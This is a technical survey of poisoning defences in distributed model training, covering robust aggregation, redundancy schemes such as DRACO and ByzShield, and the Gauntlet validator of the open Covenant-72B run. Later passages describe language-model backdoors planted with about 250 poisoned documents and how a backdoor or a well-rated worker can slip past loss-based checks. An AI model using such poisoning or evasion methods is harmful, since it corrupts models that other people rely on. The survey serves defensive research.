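Plain averaging is therefore as good as any such rule, up to a constant, when honest workers differ so much that ξ is about as large as A. The trimmed mean's error is of order δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)², where δ is the fraction of poisoned workers. When 10% of workers are poisoned, ξ² is multiplied by 0.01 for averaging and by 0.016 for the trimmed mean. When 40% are poisoned, these factors rise to 0.16 and 4.

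In the ten-worker experiments mentioned earlier, the poisoned worker had reversed labels, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on. When each worker had only one class, plain averaging was the most accurate rule for softmax regression and a small neural network on MNIST, and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, although the attack still reduced its accuracy. In this setting, a rule that discards an honest worker also discards the only correct examples of a class.

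With random shards, by contrast, plain averaging was clearly less accurate than the robust rules for softmax regression, while for the neural networks most rules came close to the accuracy without an attack. In a test on MNIST, Peng and colleagues varied how unevenly they divided the classes and how many labels they flipped. Averaging had a consistent advantage only when the division was extremely uneven. Operators who assign shards at random therefore have little reason to prefer averaging, and they have good reason to avoid it if they cannot rule out forged updates.

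The result also extends to networks without a server, in which each worker combines its neighbours' models. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, show that the error of robust rules in these networks depends on how the workers are connected, while the error of a weighted average does not. When workers have very different data, averaging can do better than robust rules if poisoned workers are more common among some honest worker's neighbours than in the whole network, or if the honest workers are poorly connected to one another.

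### Poisoned data that change every round

An attacker that can replace its data during training escapes the second constraint. Bouaziz and colleagues tested how much harm such an attacker can do using only valid images. The attacker knew the current parameters and the aggregation rule, and had data similar to the training set. In each round, it chose new images whose gradients imitated those of a known forgery attack.

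A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 reached about 67% accuracy without an attack. With plain gradient steps and averaging, forged gradients making up 1% of each batch reduced accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing. At the same 1% share, poisoned images that imitated the small-shift attack of 2019 made three of four training runs diverge. Images that imitated two other attacks only slowed training slightly.

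MultiKrum did not reliably stop poisoned images that imitated the small-shift attack. When Bouaziz and colleagues set it to tolerate 10% corruption and poisoned 5% of each batch, it accepted about 91% of these images, and accuracy fell sharply.

The optimiser made a large difference. With Adam, which rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients, forged gradients still reduced accuracy to about 10%, while poisoned images at the same 1% share left it at 66%. At a 20% share, accuracy remained above 61%, but the network took 17 to 34 passes through the data, instead of four, to reach its best result.

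Poisoned data can therefore ruin a neural network's training, although less reliably than forged updates. Earlier attacks that fixed the poisoned data in advance had reduced the accuracy of neural networks only slightly, which suggests that much of the protection comes from making the attacker commit to its data before training. A project keeps this protection if its server assigns fixed shards and can verify that workers use them, but may lose it if workers collect new data during training.

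### Backdoors and the number of poisoned documents

The comparisons so far concern loss or accuracy on ordinary examples, where the damage depends on the share of poisoned data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matching language models with and without poisoned text and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly proportional to a power of the poisoned share. If training responded smoothly to poison, that power would generally be 2. The earlier estimate that 1% of workers do 1/400 as much harm as 20% uses the same exponent. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, so the estimate is only a rough guide for language models.

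For backdoors, the absolute number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100.

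The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the backdoor. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned text. When they fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model, the number of poisoned examples again largely determined success, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

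The number 250 is not a general threshold. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) stresses that the backdoor only produced gibberish and that the models were much smaller than the leading ones. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues have since found that more harmful backdoors can survive such training in models of up to four billion parameters. These backdoors succeeded more often in larger models and caused no visible loss of ordinary ability.

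*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that about 0.13% of attempted insertions through web comments would succeed, so an outsider would need to target between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents into a training set. This is feasible with automated commenting. A corrupted worker can add the documents directly to its own shard.

A single shard could easily hold all the poisoned documents. If 100 workers divide the 260 billion tokens used for the 13-billion-parameter model, each receives 2.6 billion, about 6,200 times as many as the poisoned documents contain. With 10,000 workers, each shard would still be about 62 times as large as the poisoned set.

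If the server averages gradients and every example has equal weight, the average is the same whether the poisoned documents are in one shard or spread across many. The finding should therefore apply to a single corrupted worker that otherwise follows the protocol. It may not apply when workers train locally for hundreds of steps, because averaging could weaken a backdoor that only one worker's copy has learned. Souly and colleagues did not test this case.

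Robust aggregation would have little to detect. Only about one token in 6,200 in the corrupted worker's shard is poisoned, so many of its updates would be honest and the rest might differ only slightly from honest ones. If the attacker instead plants the documents before the operator splits the data into random shards, about 92 of the 100 workers will receive at least one. Most workers then count as corrupted, so guarantees that require f to be below n/2 no longer apply. A coordinate-wise median might suppress a document that affects only one worker's update in a round, but it could also suppress what the model should learn from rare, legitimate text.

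## Repeated shards and replicated servers

Robust aggregation rules compare updates that workers computed from different data, so an attacker can disguise a poisoned update as normal variation between honest workers. If several workers compute the same gradient from the same examples, their honest results are identical and even a small alteration is detectable, but the workers repeat each other's work. Replicating the server can also protect against a corrupted server.

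### Three copies of one gradient

Suppose the server sends the same example, x = 2 and y = 6, to three workers, at most one of which is corrupted. At w = 1 the gradient is −16, so the honest workers send −16. Whether a corrupted worker sends a million or −15.9, the server uses −16 because at least two workers sent it.

Two copies would reveal a disagreement, but not which worker caused it. To outvote f corrupted workers, the server needs 2f + 1 copies, because with only 2f the corrupted workers could all send the same false value and force a tie. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proved that, however the messages are encoded, at least 2f + 1 workers must process each example if the server is to recover the exact gradient no matter which f workers are corrupted. With ten corrupted workers among 50, each example needs 21 copies, so the 50 workers process only as much distinct data as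 2.4 workers would without copying.

A server that can compute some gradients itself needs fewer copies. At least one of any f + 1 workers is honest, so if they all return the same gradient, it is correct. If they disagree, the server can compute the gradient itself. *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations* (2025) studies this kind of combination of replication and local computation.

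Voting protects only against forged updates. If the examples themselves are poisoned, every honest worker in the group returns the same poisoned gradient, and that gradient wins the vote.

### DRACO

DRACO has two ways to assign the work. In the simpler one, the server divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1 and gives each group its own part of the minibatch. It takes a majority vote within each group and adds up the winning gradients. The number of workers must be a multiple of 2f + 1.

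The alternative, a cyclic code, works for other numbers too. The server arranges the parts of the minibatch in a circle, and each worker computes gradients for 2f + 1 neighbouring parts and sends one weighted sum. Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four workers and four gradients, where each worker computes three of the gradients and one worker may be corrupted. One set of weights that works is

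zᵢ = Σ (k − i) · gₖ, summed over k = 1 to 4,

where zᵢ is worker i's message. The weight of gᵢ is zero, so worker i does not need that gradient. For any two honest workers i and j,

zᵢ − zⱼ = (j − i) · (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄),

so the server can calculate the total from any two honest messages. If the gradients are 4, 1, 2 and 3, the total is 10 and the correct messages are 14, 4, −6 and −16. Suppose worker 3 sends 0 instead of −6. The three pairs without worker 3 all give a total of 10, while the pairs with worker 3 give 7, 4 and 16. The server accepts 10, the only answer that recurs.

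DRACO identifies the corrupted workers with a method based on the Fourier transform, because checking every combination would take too long in a large system. It then calculates the total from the other workers' messages.

Both schemes produce exactly the model that training without an attack would have produced, so any proof that ordinary training converges still applies, without limits on minibatch noise.

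Chen and colleagues tested DRACO with 45 workers, five of them corrupted. The table gives the average seconds per round for ResNet-152, a large image classifier, when the corrupted workers sent a constant vector.

| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and aggregation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 30 |
| DRACO, groups | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68 |
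| DRACO, cyclic code | 23.1 | 39.4 | 12.6 | 75 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 254 |

DRACO took 2.3 to 2.5 times as long as plain averaging, even though tolerating five corrupted workers requires 11 copies. Communication took most of the time in this test, so the extra computing mattered less. In training where computing gradients takes most of the time, the slowdown would be closer to elevenfold. The geometric median was also an unusually slow method to compare against. In the AggregaThor tests described earlier, MultiKrum added only 19% to training time.

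Later research has tried to reduce the number of copies. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) argues that exact recovery demands too much computation and storage from workers. It still gives each worker several subsets of the data, but combines the coded gradients with a robust rule instead of recovering the exact total. Workers with overlapping data send more similar updates, so a poisoned update is harder to hide among them. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (2026) raises the same objection to exact recovery and combines cyclic coding with compressed messages.

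### DETOX

DRACO needs so many copies because all the corrupted workers might be in the same group. *DETOX* (Rajput, Wang and colleagues, 2019) assigns workers to small groups at random, so few groups are likely to have a corrupted majority.

1. The server divides the workers at random into groups of, for example, three, and each group computes one gradient.
2. It takes a majority vote in each group. If there is no majority, it uses a vector of zeros.
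3. It averages the winning vectors in a few larger groups and applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the averages.

With 45 workers, five of them corrupted, there are 15 groups of three. Each group has a 2.9% chance of a corrupted majority, so the attacker wins an average of 0.43 of the 15 votes. Voting reduces the forged share of the vectors reaching the robust rule from 11% to an average of 2.9%.

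The average combines two different outcomes, because DETOX keeps the same groups throughout training. In about 60% of draws, no group has a corrupted majority, so the attacker never wins a vote. In the other 40%, the attacker controls at least one group's vote in every round, and the protection depends on the robust rule.

Rajput and colleagues tested this arrangement against the small-shift attack of 2019. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes.

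| Robust rule | CIFAR-10, rule alone | CIFAR-10, with DETOX | CIFAR-100, rule alone | CIFAR-100, with DETOX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.7% | 86.2% | 8.6% | 59.5% |
| MultiKrum | 45.2% | 80.3% | 17.2% | 43.0% |
| Bulyan | 42.6% | 76.8% | 11.1% | 46.8% |

The comparison favours DETOX somewhat, because each of its workers processed 96 images per round, compared with 32 under the ordinary rules. With the same amount of computing, the ordinary rules could have used minibatches three times as large, which would have reduced the noise that hides the attack. Still, DETOX made each round up to three times as fast, because the server had fewer vectors to aggregate, which saved more time than the extra gradients took to compute.

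Rajput and colleagues prove that the number of votes lost stays roughly constant if the group size grows with the logarithm of the number of corrupted workers. The proof requires fewer than one worker in 40 to be corrupted, so it does not cover the experiments, in which one in nine was corrupted.

### ByzShield

Random groups offer little protection if an attacker can learn the assignment and then choose which workers to corrupt. An attacker who corrupts two workers in a group of three controls its vote. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) assigns the work so that any two workers share little of it.

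Their example has 15 workers and splits each minibatch into 25 parts, arranged in a grid with rows i and columns j numbered from 0 to 4. Each worker computes five parts and each part goes to three workers, as follows:

- Workers 0 to 4: worker s receives the parts where i + j leaves a remainder of s when divided by 5.
- Workers 5 to 9: the same rule with 2i + j.
- Workers 10 to 14: the same rule with 3i + j.

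These patterns are Latin squares, grids in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. Two workers from the same set share no part, and two from different sets share exactly one, because their two equations have a single solution. For instance, worker 0 has parts 0, 9, 13, 17 and 21, and worker 5 has parts 0, 8, 11, 19 and 22. If both are corrupted, they outvote the honest worker only on part 0.

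The table shows how much of the gradient an attacker can distort by choosing the worst possible set of workers. The second column applies to DETOX and any other scheme that uses separate groups of three.

| Corrupted workers among 15 | Separate groups of three | ByzShield | No copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 13% |
| 3 | 20% | 12% | 20% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% | 27% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 33% |
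| 6 | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| 7 | 60% | 56% | 47% |

Separate groups usually do worse against this attacker than using no copies, even though the workers do three times as much computing. ByzShield helps with up to five corrupted workers, but with six or more it also does worse than using no copies.

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and five copies of each part, taking the median of the winning gradients. Under the strongest attacks, ByzShield's accuracy was on average about 20% higher than the other methods'. When nine workers sent reversed gradients, they won 60% of the votes in DETOX, and its accuracy stayed at 10%, no better than guessing. They won 36% of the votes in ByzShield, which still reached a fairly high accuracy, although MultiKrum without copies did better in that test.

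When three workers were corrupted, training took 3.1 hours with an ordinary median, 4 hours with DETOX and 10.8 hours with ByzShield. Both redundant methods computed five times as many gradients as the median. ByzShield was slower than DETOX because each worker sent five separate gradients per round instead of one.

Whether ByzShield is worth the extra time depends on the threat. DETOX's random assignment suits defective chips, which fail regardless of how workers are grouped. ByzShield's assumption better fits an intruder who can choose which machines to break into.

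### What a vote requires

A majority vote works only if honest workers return exactly the same numbers, and different machines often do not. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. In a common number format, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if the first two numbers are added first and 0.6 if the last two are. Processors that divide a long sum differently can therefore return slightly different gradients from the same data. The workers must also make the same random choices, such as which parts of the network to switch off temporarily during training.

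Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy made sure that the honest workers in their tests returned identical gradients. Where this is impossible, they suggest treating nearly equal gradients as votes for the same answer. An attacker can then alter the result slightly, but much less than when honest updates differ widely. If the server accepts differences of up to a thousandth of the full gradient's length, an attacker can shift a vote by about that much, while the noise in an honest update in the earlier language-model example was 2.8 times the gradient's length. A suitable limit is harder to set for pseudo-gradients because rounding differences may have grown over hundreds of local training steps.

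Replication also requires that several workers be allowed to see the same data. Privacy rules that out in federated learning, a limit Rajput and colleagues acknowledge for DETOX. Replication suits data centres and training on public text.

### Slow workers and silent ones

Engineers first used coded gradients to avoid waiting for slow workers. If up to f workers may be late but none sends false values, f + 1 copies of each gradient are enough, because at least one arrives on time. *Binary Cyclic Gradient Coding* (2026) studies codes of this kind, which recover the exact gradient from the fastest n − f of n workers. *Approximate Gradient Coding for Distributed Learning with Heterogeneous Stragglers* (2025) studies codes that recover an estimate of the gradient instead.

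A system can have some workers that return nothing and others that return corrupted results at the same time. *Robust Berrut-Approximated Coded Computing via Discrete Cosine Transforms* (2026) counts the two kinds separately. A simple vote needs one extra copy for each worker that returns nothing and two for each that returns a corrupted result, so tolerating one of each requires four copies.

If messages can take any length of time, the server can't distinguish a late update from one that will never arrive. If it waits for all n updates, one corrupted worker can block training forever by sending nothing, so the server must proceed once it has n − f updates.

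The updates the server leaves out may all be honest. In the earlier example with seven workers, two of which send −10, the server would proceed after five updates. If the honest workers that send 1.1 and 1.4 are slow, it receives −10, −10, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The median falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and the corrupted share rises from two in seven to two in five. An attacker who can delay other workers' messages, for instance by flooding their connections, can choose which honest updates to exclude.

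A defence needs more workers when the server uses only n − f of the n updates. In the worst case, those updates include all f forged ones and n − 2f honest ones. The honest ones are a majority only if n is greater than 3f, compared with 2f when the server receives every update. For f = 2, the minimum rises from five workers to seven.

A time limit avoids this problem if the operator knows how long an honest message can take. The server waits that long and treats any worker that has not replied as failed. Assuming a known maximum delay is reasonable inside a data centre, but much less so for phones that lose their connection or volunteers on home networks.

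### Replicating the server

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) notes that many defences against corrupted workers rely on a trusted parameter server. Li and colleagues protect against crashes by having servers store copies of each other's parameters, but this does not protect against a corrupted server, which can change the parameters before the others copy them.

The classical solution is to run several servers that agree on every update and its order. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*, consider this impractical because the servers would have to exchange vectors of hundreds of megabytes repeatedly. They argue that training does not need perfect agreement, since servers with slightly different parameters can still arrive at a good model. Their design is meant for organisations with several branches, such as banks or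 hospitals, that do not want to trust any single machine.

Their method, ByzSGD, gives every server a complete copy of the model. A round goes as follows.

1. Each server sends its parameters to every worker.
2. Each worker waits for a fixed number of copies, takes their coordinate-wise median and computes a gradient at the result.
3. Each worker sends its gradient to every server.
4. Each server waits for a fixed number of gradients, combines them with a robust rule and updates its own copy of the parameters.

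The servers' copies of the parameters gradually diverge because the servers may have received different gradients. At regular intervals (every 333 rounds in the tests), the servers exchange parameters and each takes the median.

Suppose there are five servers and the four honest ones hold 1.00, 1.02, 1.04 and 1.06 for some parameter. The corrupted server can send 50 to one worker and −50 to another, a tactic that was useless when all messages went to a single honest server. If each worker waits for four copies, the first might receive 1.00, 1.02, 1.06 and 50, with a median of 1.04. The second might receive −50, 1.00, 1.02 and 1.06, with a median of 1.01. Both medians lie between honest values.

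With three copies, the median would also stay within the honest range, but it could fall at the edge. For example, the median of −50, 1.00 and 1.06 is 1.00, so a server at one end of the range might stay there. The fourth copy pulls the median inward when the honest values differ, which brings the servers closer together on average.

ByzSGD needs at least 3f + 2 servers to tolerate f corrupted ones, so it needs five servers to tolerate one. To tolerate w corrupted workers, it needs at least 3w + 1 workers, or 2w + 1 if message delays have a known limit.

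The robust rule is minimum-diameter averaging. The server examines every group that leaves out f of the updates, and averages the group whose two most distant members are closest together. Like the majority approach that Blanchard and colleagues rejected, this is practical only for small numbers of workers (20 updates and f = 5 give 15,504 groups), but it tolerates more noise than Krum. With eight workers, one of them corrupted, the full gradient must be longer than 2/7 of the typical noise in an honest update, whereas Krum requires it to be longer than 4.4 times the noise. The language-model example, where noise is 2.8 times the gradient, meets the 2/7 condition.

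El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested ByzSGD with up to 20 workers and six servers, on models of up to 63 million parameters. Compared with standard TensorFlow, the throughput overhead was 24–176% when message delays had a known limit and 28–220% when they did not. These figures must mean extra time per update, since throughput cannot fall by more than 100%, so the slowest updates took 3.2 times as long. Much of the overhead comes from communication, because every worker exchanges full vectors with several servers instead of one.

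In the main test of ByzSGD, on CIFAR-10, TensorFlow reached 60% accuracy in 268 seconds, and the slowest version of ByzSGD took about 32% longer. ByzSGD's final accuracy was about 5% lower than TensorFlow's.

Training succeeded in four tests with one corrupted server, which reversed the parameters, set a tenth of them to zero, replaced them with random numbers, or multiplied each by 1.035. But replicating the server did not protect against corrupted workers. Accuracy fell from 67% to about 40% when eight of 20 workers used the small-shift attack.

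### LIUBEI

Much of ByzSGD's traffic comes from sending every server's parameters to every worker. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019) proposes LIUBEI, in which each worker usually fetches only one server's copy of the parameters. To check this copy, the worker predicts the new parameters by taking a step with its own latest gradient, and then applies two filters to the copy.

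The first filter measures how quickly the gradient changes. The worker computes a gradient at the received parameters and divides the distance between this gradient and the previous one by the length of the predicted step. If the result is too large compared with earlier rounds, the worker rejects the parameters. Kardam, a 2018 system for training in which the server does not wait for all workers, used a similar test to reject gradients. The second filter rejects parameters that are too far from the worker's prediction. After a rejection, the worker tries the next server.

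LIUBEI needs 3f + 1 servers to tolerate f corrupted ones, so four servers are enough to tolerate one corrupted server. It assumes that message delays have a known limit, that the shards are random, and that machines can verify who sent each message. The servers still compare their copies at regular intervals.

In tests without attacks, LIUBEI took about 24% longer than TensorFlow to reach the same accuracy and lost about 5% of final accuracy. It processed up to 70% more updates per second than GuanYu, the first version of ByzSGD. The 2020 version of ByzSGD uses the same filters when delays have a known limit. No corrupted copy passed both filters in tests with one corrupted server, and the workers rejected fewer than 1% of honest copies.

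El Mhamdi and colleagues tested only four simple kinds of server attack. Their distance filter is also loose. With 20 workers, eight of them possibly corrupted, and 333 rounds between the servers' comparisons, it accepts parameters that differ from the worker's prediction by 375 ordinary gradient steps or more. An attacker who also passed the first filter could do serious damage. Because workers take turns among the servers, about three of the 12 honest workers would fetch the corrupted copy in any round and compute their gradients at the wrong parameters. With the eight corrupted workers, that would make 11 of the 20, more than any aggregation rule can tolerate.

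## Language-model training open to unvetted workers

Some projects train language models on strangers' computers so that people without a large data centre can pool their machines. Checking updates by replicating the work would use much of the pooled capacity, and comparing updates with each other is difficult because honest pseudo-gradients from language models can be nearly perpendicular. Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues described in March 2026, relied instead on testing whether an update improves the model.

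### How Covenant-72B divides the server's job

The run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own digital token. Instead of using a parameter server, the run split the server's work among cloud storage, a validator and the workers.

1. Each worker trained for 30 steps on its assigned text, which took 20 minutes, and uploaded a compressed pseudo-gradient to its own storage bucket at the cloud company Cloudflare.
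2. The validator, a machine that scores updates, read the buckets and published a list of up to 20 workers.
3. Every worker downloaded the listed updates, averaged them and applied the average to its own copy of the model.

All workers started from the same parameters and applied the same average, so their copies stayed identical. The exchange took about 70 seconds per round, which left the GPUs training 94.5% of the time.

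Workers could join without approval but needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, enough to hold the whole model. At least 70 identities contributed over the run. On average, 24.4 workers submitted updates each round and the validator selected 16.9, so each selected worker supplied about 6% of the averaged update.

INTELLECT-1, the earlier run that admitted only approved participants, trained a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 14 machines with eight GPUs each. It combined updates by all-reduce, so no machine had a full set of individual updates to test. Every participant can read the updates in Covenant's buckets, which makes it possible to test each one but also lets a worker copy someone else's.

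### Compressed updates

A full update for 72 billion parameters takes up 288 gigabytes at 32 bits per number. SparseLoCo, the variant of DiLoCo mentioned earlier, sends only the largest entries and saves the rest for later rounds. With Δᵣ(t) as worker r's pseudo-gradient, the worker computes

Δ̂ᵣ(t) = Q(Top-k(β · eᵣ(t−1) + Δᵣ(t)))

eᵣ(t) = β · eᵣ(t−1) + Δᵣ(t) − Δ̂ᵣ(t),

and everyone then applies

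θ(t) = θ(t−1) − α · (1/n) · Σ Δ̂ᵣ(t).

Top-k keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero, Q rounds what remains to a few bits, and eᵣ is a private store of what the worker has not yet sent. Each round, the worker multiplies the store by a factor β, which was 0.95 for Covenant-72B. Suppose a worker may send one entry out of four and its pseudo-gradient is (5, −1, 3, 0.5). It sends the 5 and stores (0, −1, 3, 0.5). If its next pseudo-gradient is (1, −1, 2, 0), adding 0.95 times the store gives (1, −1.95, 4.85, 0.475), so it sends the third entry, 4.85.

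Covenant's workers sent 64 of every 4,096 entries in each update, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position. This made each update 146 times smaller, reducing it to about two gigabytes. In tests on a 512-million-parameter model, Sarfi and colleagues sent about 3% of the entries and reached a loss of 2.70, close to the 2.69 of ordinary data-parallel training.

Compression rules out some of the defences described earlier. A coordinate-wise median is zero for any parameter unless at least nine of 17 workers send an entry for it. Each worker sends one entry in 64, so that could happen for at most 3% of the parameters.

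The finished model performed about as well as centrally trained models of similar size. The table gives accuracy on exam questions (MMLU), school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and choosing the right continuation of a passage (HellaSwag).

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (approved workers) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7% | 44.8% | 70.3% |
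| Covenant-72B (open to anyone) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1% | 56.8% | 80.6% |
| LLM360 K2 (one cluster) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5% | 53.8% | 82.9% |
| Llama 2 (one cluster) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6% | 57.4% | 84.3% |

The models differ in their data and training recipes, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of open participation. Still, it suggests that updates from unvetted workers didn't greatly reduce ordinary ability. According to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), the openly trained model resembles a standard model from 2023 or 2024 and is a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

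### Testing an update by its effect on the loss

Covenant's validator used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues introduced in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025). Its main test applies one worker's update to a copy of the model and measures the loss on random training text before and after:

loss score = L(θ) − L(θ − η · Δᵣ).

A positive score means the update helped. The test step η is smaller than the real learning rate because a single update is noisier than an average and a long step could make a good update look harmful.

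Xie, Koyejo and Gupta proposed a similar test in 2018 as part of a method called Zeno, which also subtracts a penalty for large updates. The server then averages the updates with the highest scores. Zeno requires only one honest worker, whereas rules that compare workers with each other need a majority, because Zeno's server tests updates on its own data. A federated project may lack such data, but it is easy to obtain when a model trains on public text.

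The earlier model with two parameters and three workers illustrates the arithmetic. At θ = (1, 1), the three examples have losses of 4, 1 and 9. The table shows the result of applying each possible update with a test step of 0.05.

| Update | Loss score, averaged over all three examples | Gain on the sender's own example | Average gain on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1, honest: (−4, 0) | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
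| Worker 2, honest: (0, −2) | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Worker 3, honest: (−6, −6) | 1.62 | 3.24 | 0.81 |
| Worker 1, copying worker 3: (−6, −6) | 1.62 | 1.11 | 1.88 |
| Worker 3, reversed: (6, 6) | −1.98 | −3.96 | −0.99 |

The reversed update can be detected from its loss score, but the copied update still gets a full score. To catch copying, Gauntlet assigns each worker its own text in every round and compares the update's gain on that text with its gain on other text. Worker 1's honest update helps more on its assigned example than on the others, but the copy helps less on the example assigned to the worker who submitted it.

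Worker 2 is honest and still fails this comparison, because its update happens to help worker 3's example more than its own. Gauntlet therefore averages the results over time. After each test it updates a number μ for the worker:

μ ← γ · μ + (1 − γ) · (+1 or −1).

The last term is +1 if the assigned text gained more and −1 if it gained less. γ sets how slowly old results lose weight. A worker that trains on its assigned text should pass more often than it fails, which keeps μ above zero. A worker that ignores the text should pass about half the time, so its μ stays near zero.

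### From scores to a list of workers

Loss scores vary a lot from round to round, even for a worker whose behaviour doesn't change, but the order of the workers within a round is more stable. Gauntlet therefore ranks the workers it tests in each round and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games. A worker's final score is its rating multiplied by μ.

Loss tests take computing time, so the validator applies them to only a few workers per round. It checks many more for simple faults, such as a late upload or a wrong format. It also asks each worker for two parameters from every tensor (a block of the network's parameters), and compares them with its own:

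synchronisation score = (1/(αN)) · Σ |θᵢ(validator) − θᵢ(worker)|, summed over the N parameters.

In the 2025 run, each parameter moved up or down by exactly the learning rate α in every round, so this score estimates how many rounds a worker's copy has drifted. If α is 0.001 and four parameters differ by 0.002, 0.004, 0 and 0.002, the score is 2, which is under the run's limit of 3. Each time a worker fails one of these quick checks, Gauntlet multiplies its μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce μ to less than a quarter of its earlier value.

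Payment grows with the square of a worker's margin over the lowest score. This encourages a participant with ten GPUs to run one strong worker instead of ten weak ones, although an attacker who doesn't care about payment can ignore the incentive.

Gauntlet also controls the length of updates, for the same purpose as norm clipping. In the 2025 run, it rescaled every update to the same length before averaging, and for Covenant-72B it scaled them relative to the median length. An enormous forged update therefore has no more influence than an ordinary one. Lidin and colleagues consider the rescaling safe because workers with random shards should send updates of similar length anyway.

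### The first open run

Gauntlet's first live test trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model for 20,000 rounds, and anyone could register. The workers averaged the updates of the 15 highest-scoring workers, and the validators tested five workers' losses per round.

The model performed about as well as one that the team trained conventionally for the same number of steps. Both models scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, and their scores on two other benchmarks were within half a percentage point of each other. However, the open run may have used more text. The conventional model trained on 120 billion tokens, while the open run used an estimated 100 to 200 billion, because participants could process as much as they liked.

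Gauntlet tests workers' results instead of repeating their calculations, partly to leave workers free to improve on the standard recipe. Lidin and colleagues point out that exact verification would reject a worker that did so, for instance by using more data than the recipe specified.

They also acknowledge two ways to evade the system. Some malicious behaviour may not affect the scores, and a worker may send one harmful update before its score falls. The sampling rate makes the second problem worse because, with at least 15 workers and five loss tests per round, a selected worker has at most a one-in-three chance of being tested in any round. A worker could build up a good rating, send a harmful update and probably avoid a test in that round. In the 2025 run, rescaling limits the damage to one fifteenth of one round's average.

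In the team's simulations, a worker that processed twice as much text received a higher rating, and one whose copy of the model was three rounds behind received a lower one. The simulations did not include a deliberate attack. The team reports that rescaling greatly reduced the effect of bad updates in practice, but the live run had no control group against which to measure the reduction.

Attackers could also target the validator. Bittensor combines several validators' scores to decide payments, and each validator risks losing tokens if it misbehaves. But in the 2025 run, only the validator with the most tokens at stake published the list of selected workers and the saved model from which newcomers started. Anyone who controlled that validator could have chosen whose updates entered the model.

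Control of the wider network also caused conflict. Covenant AI, the company that led the 72-billion-parameter run, left Bittensor in April 2026. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control of the network and suspending payments to Covenant's projects. Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend them, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). The allegations were about money and governance, not poisoned updates, but whoever sets the payments can influence who trains the model.

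### Why a loss test can miss a backdoor

For a small test step, the loss score is approximately η times the inner product of the update and the gradient of the loss on the test text. If an attacker adds a component perpendicular to this gradient, the score hardly changes. A backdoor can supply such a component because it affects the model's output only when its trigger is present, and random text almost never contains the trigger.

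Suppose the two-parameter model had a third parameter, multiplied by an input x₃ that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Worker 1 could send (−4, 0, −4) instead of (−4, 0, 0). All three examples have x₃ = 0, so worker 1's row of the table would not change. Comparing assigned and unassigned text would not reveal the backdoor either, since the worker did train on its assigned example. In a real network, ordinary and triggered inputs share most parameters, so a backdoor may leave some trace in the loss, but the trace could be far smaller than the usual variation between rounds.

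An attack need not use much poisoned text. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would make up less than 4% of the 11.8 million tokens that one Covenant worker processed in a round, and the main phase of training took roughly 5,500 rounds. It is unclear how much of the backdoor would survive averaging, because one worker supplies only about 6% of each average.

*Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It found that one malicious participant in joint language-model training could plant triggers that worked 80% of the time, while server-side checks detected the participant only 7% of the time.

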